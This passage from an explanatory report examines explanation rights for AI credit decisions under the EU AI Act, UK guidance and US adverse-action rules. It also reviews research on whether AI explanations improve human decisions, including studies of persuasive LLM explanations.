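The GDPR right may not help if a loan officer considers the model's score and then makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases because it applies to decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation if they consider that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

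The organisation has to explain what role the AI system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The target is therefore the organisation's decision, which may differ from the model's prediction. If a loan officer refused B because of both the model's score and a missed rent payment, even a perfect explanation of the score would leave out the rent payment. Explaining the AI system's role takes more general information, such as whether officers can overrule the score and how often they do.

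It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. An amendment this year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendment leaves other application dates unchanged. Read literally, these provisions mean that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

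A lender could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so the right has nothing to apply to before December 2027. Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also exempts high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III applied, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the relevant date for credit scoring is December 2027, as seems likely, a private lender's existing system could remain exempt for years. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request from B.

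### UK guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance distinguishes explanations of the process behind an AI system from explanations of its outcome for one person. An organisation might need a process explanation to show that it designed and tested the system responsibly, and an outcome explanation to tell B why it refused the loan.

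The regulator put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so details may have changed. The Act relaxes the UK's restrictions on automated decisions, but organisations must still give people information about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they use AI. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors they actually considered or scored. They can't leave out a principal reason because the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough either, according to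 the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

The target is one decision, and lenders don't have to explain the general logic or even say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They may give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". B's lender could therefore give the reasons as "region" and "debt", which would alert B to a possible objection but wouldn't reveal that paying off 0.5 would be enough.

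Under the interpretation, a lender can choose the reasons in several ways. For example, it can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. In the loan model, income counts as positive points, and debt and living in the region count as negative points. Suppose the people who just passed all earn 2. Half live in the region and owe 2, and the other half live elsewhere and owe 3. Suppose also that all applicants earn 4 and owe 1.5 on average, and that half live in the region.

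| | Income | Debt | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's points | 2 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Average for people who just passed | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| B's shortfall against them | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average for all applicants | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| B's shortfall against them | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

B falls short only on region when compared with people who just passed. Against all applicants, B has three shortfalls and region is the smallest, so a lender that gave only two reasons would leave it out. Choosing a reference for Shapley values poses the same problem, but here the choice could determine whether B learns about the region flag. People who just passed are the better comparison if B wants to object, because comparing B with them shows what separated B from approval.

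The CFPB gave more specific advice about AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), telling lenders that use complex models not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision. It withdrew this circular and a 2022 one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The official interpretation still requires accurate reasons, so the withdrawal doesn't permit a lender to tell B that the problem was "length of employment", which the loan model doesn't use.

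### Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer who reviews B's refusal has a different purpose from B. The officer needs to judge whether the model is right in this case. An explanation is useful to officers if it helps them accept good predictions and reject bad ones.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made yes-or-no judgments. Most of the explanations concerned single predictions, though some described the model more generally. People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given only the predictions by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller advantage means that the average person with explanations did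 better than about 54% of people who saw only predictions.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it wasn't statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement over working alone therefore seems to come from the predictions.

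The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. These experiments measured how often people classified cases correctly. None measured whether someone like B could use an explanation to correct a mistake or win an appeal, so the result for counterfactuals doesn't undermine the Court of Justice's suggestion.

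Haag interprets the results using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits their task, because converting it themselves takes effort and causes mistakes. "B needed 0.5 less debt" suits an applicant planning what to do, but an officer who wants to know whether B will repay has to work out what it implies. The theory could explain why the same kind of explanation helps in one experiment and not in another. However, Haag didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test the theory.

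Another possibility is that people in experiments rarely get a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review. It compared people working with AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. This is a harder test than Haag's, since a team can do better than unaided people and still do worse than the AI.

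When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people received both, the teams did better than the better partner by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Only 10 of the 74 studies provided correct answers in any condition, and none assigned this feedback at random. Differences between the tasks could therefore explain the result, although it remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics.

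If they are right, lending is a difficult setting for explanations. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and will never find out whether B would have repaid. A lender could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the model's prediction and explanation before the outcome. This wouldn't help much with applicants like B, because the model has always refused them and so there are no outcomes to show.

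Explanations may also fail because they add too little to what people already know, as in the product-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Guo and colleagues estimated that full use of the text could still have raised accuracy by roughly 15% compared with having only the AI's prediction, and by roughly 10% in the hotel-review experiment.

Explanations sometimes help professionals. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same doctors worked under both conditions, so practice could have contributed to the gain. Haag excluded studies of this design for that reason.

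*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice made clinicians trust the AI less, as a good explanation should.

Fluent explanations from language models carry the opposite risk. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none. A loan officer who reads a convincing account of B's excessive debt may be less likely to ask about the region flag.

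Developers can help people make more accurate decisions by training a language model on how its explanations affect those decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell human writing from AI writing. They were right 63.8% of the time with explanations from a model trained this way, between 51.2% and 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation, and 50.2% with the text alone.

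Training on a language model's decisions instead of people's was much less effective, with an accuracy of 55.2%. Before any such training, the language model could already use the explanations to reach 76.4%, while people did little better than guessing. A lender that tested its explanations only on a language model could therefore greatly overestimate how much they would help its loan officers.
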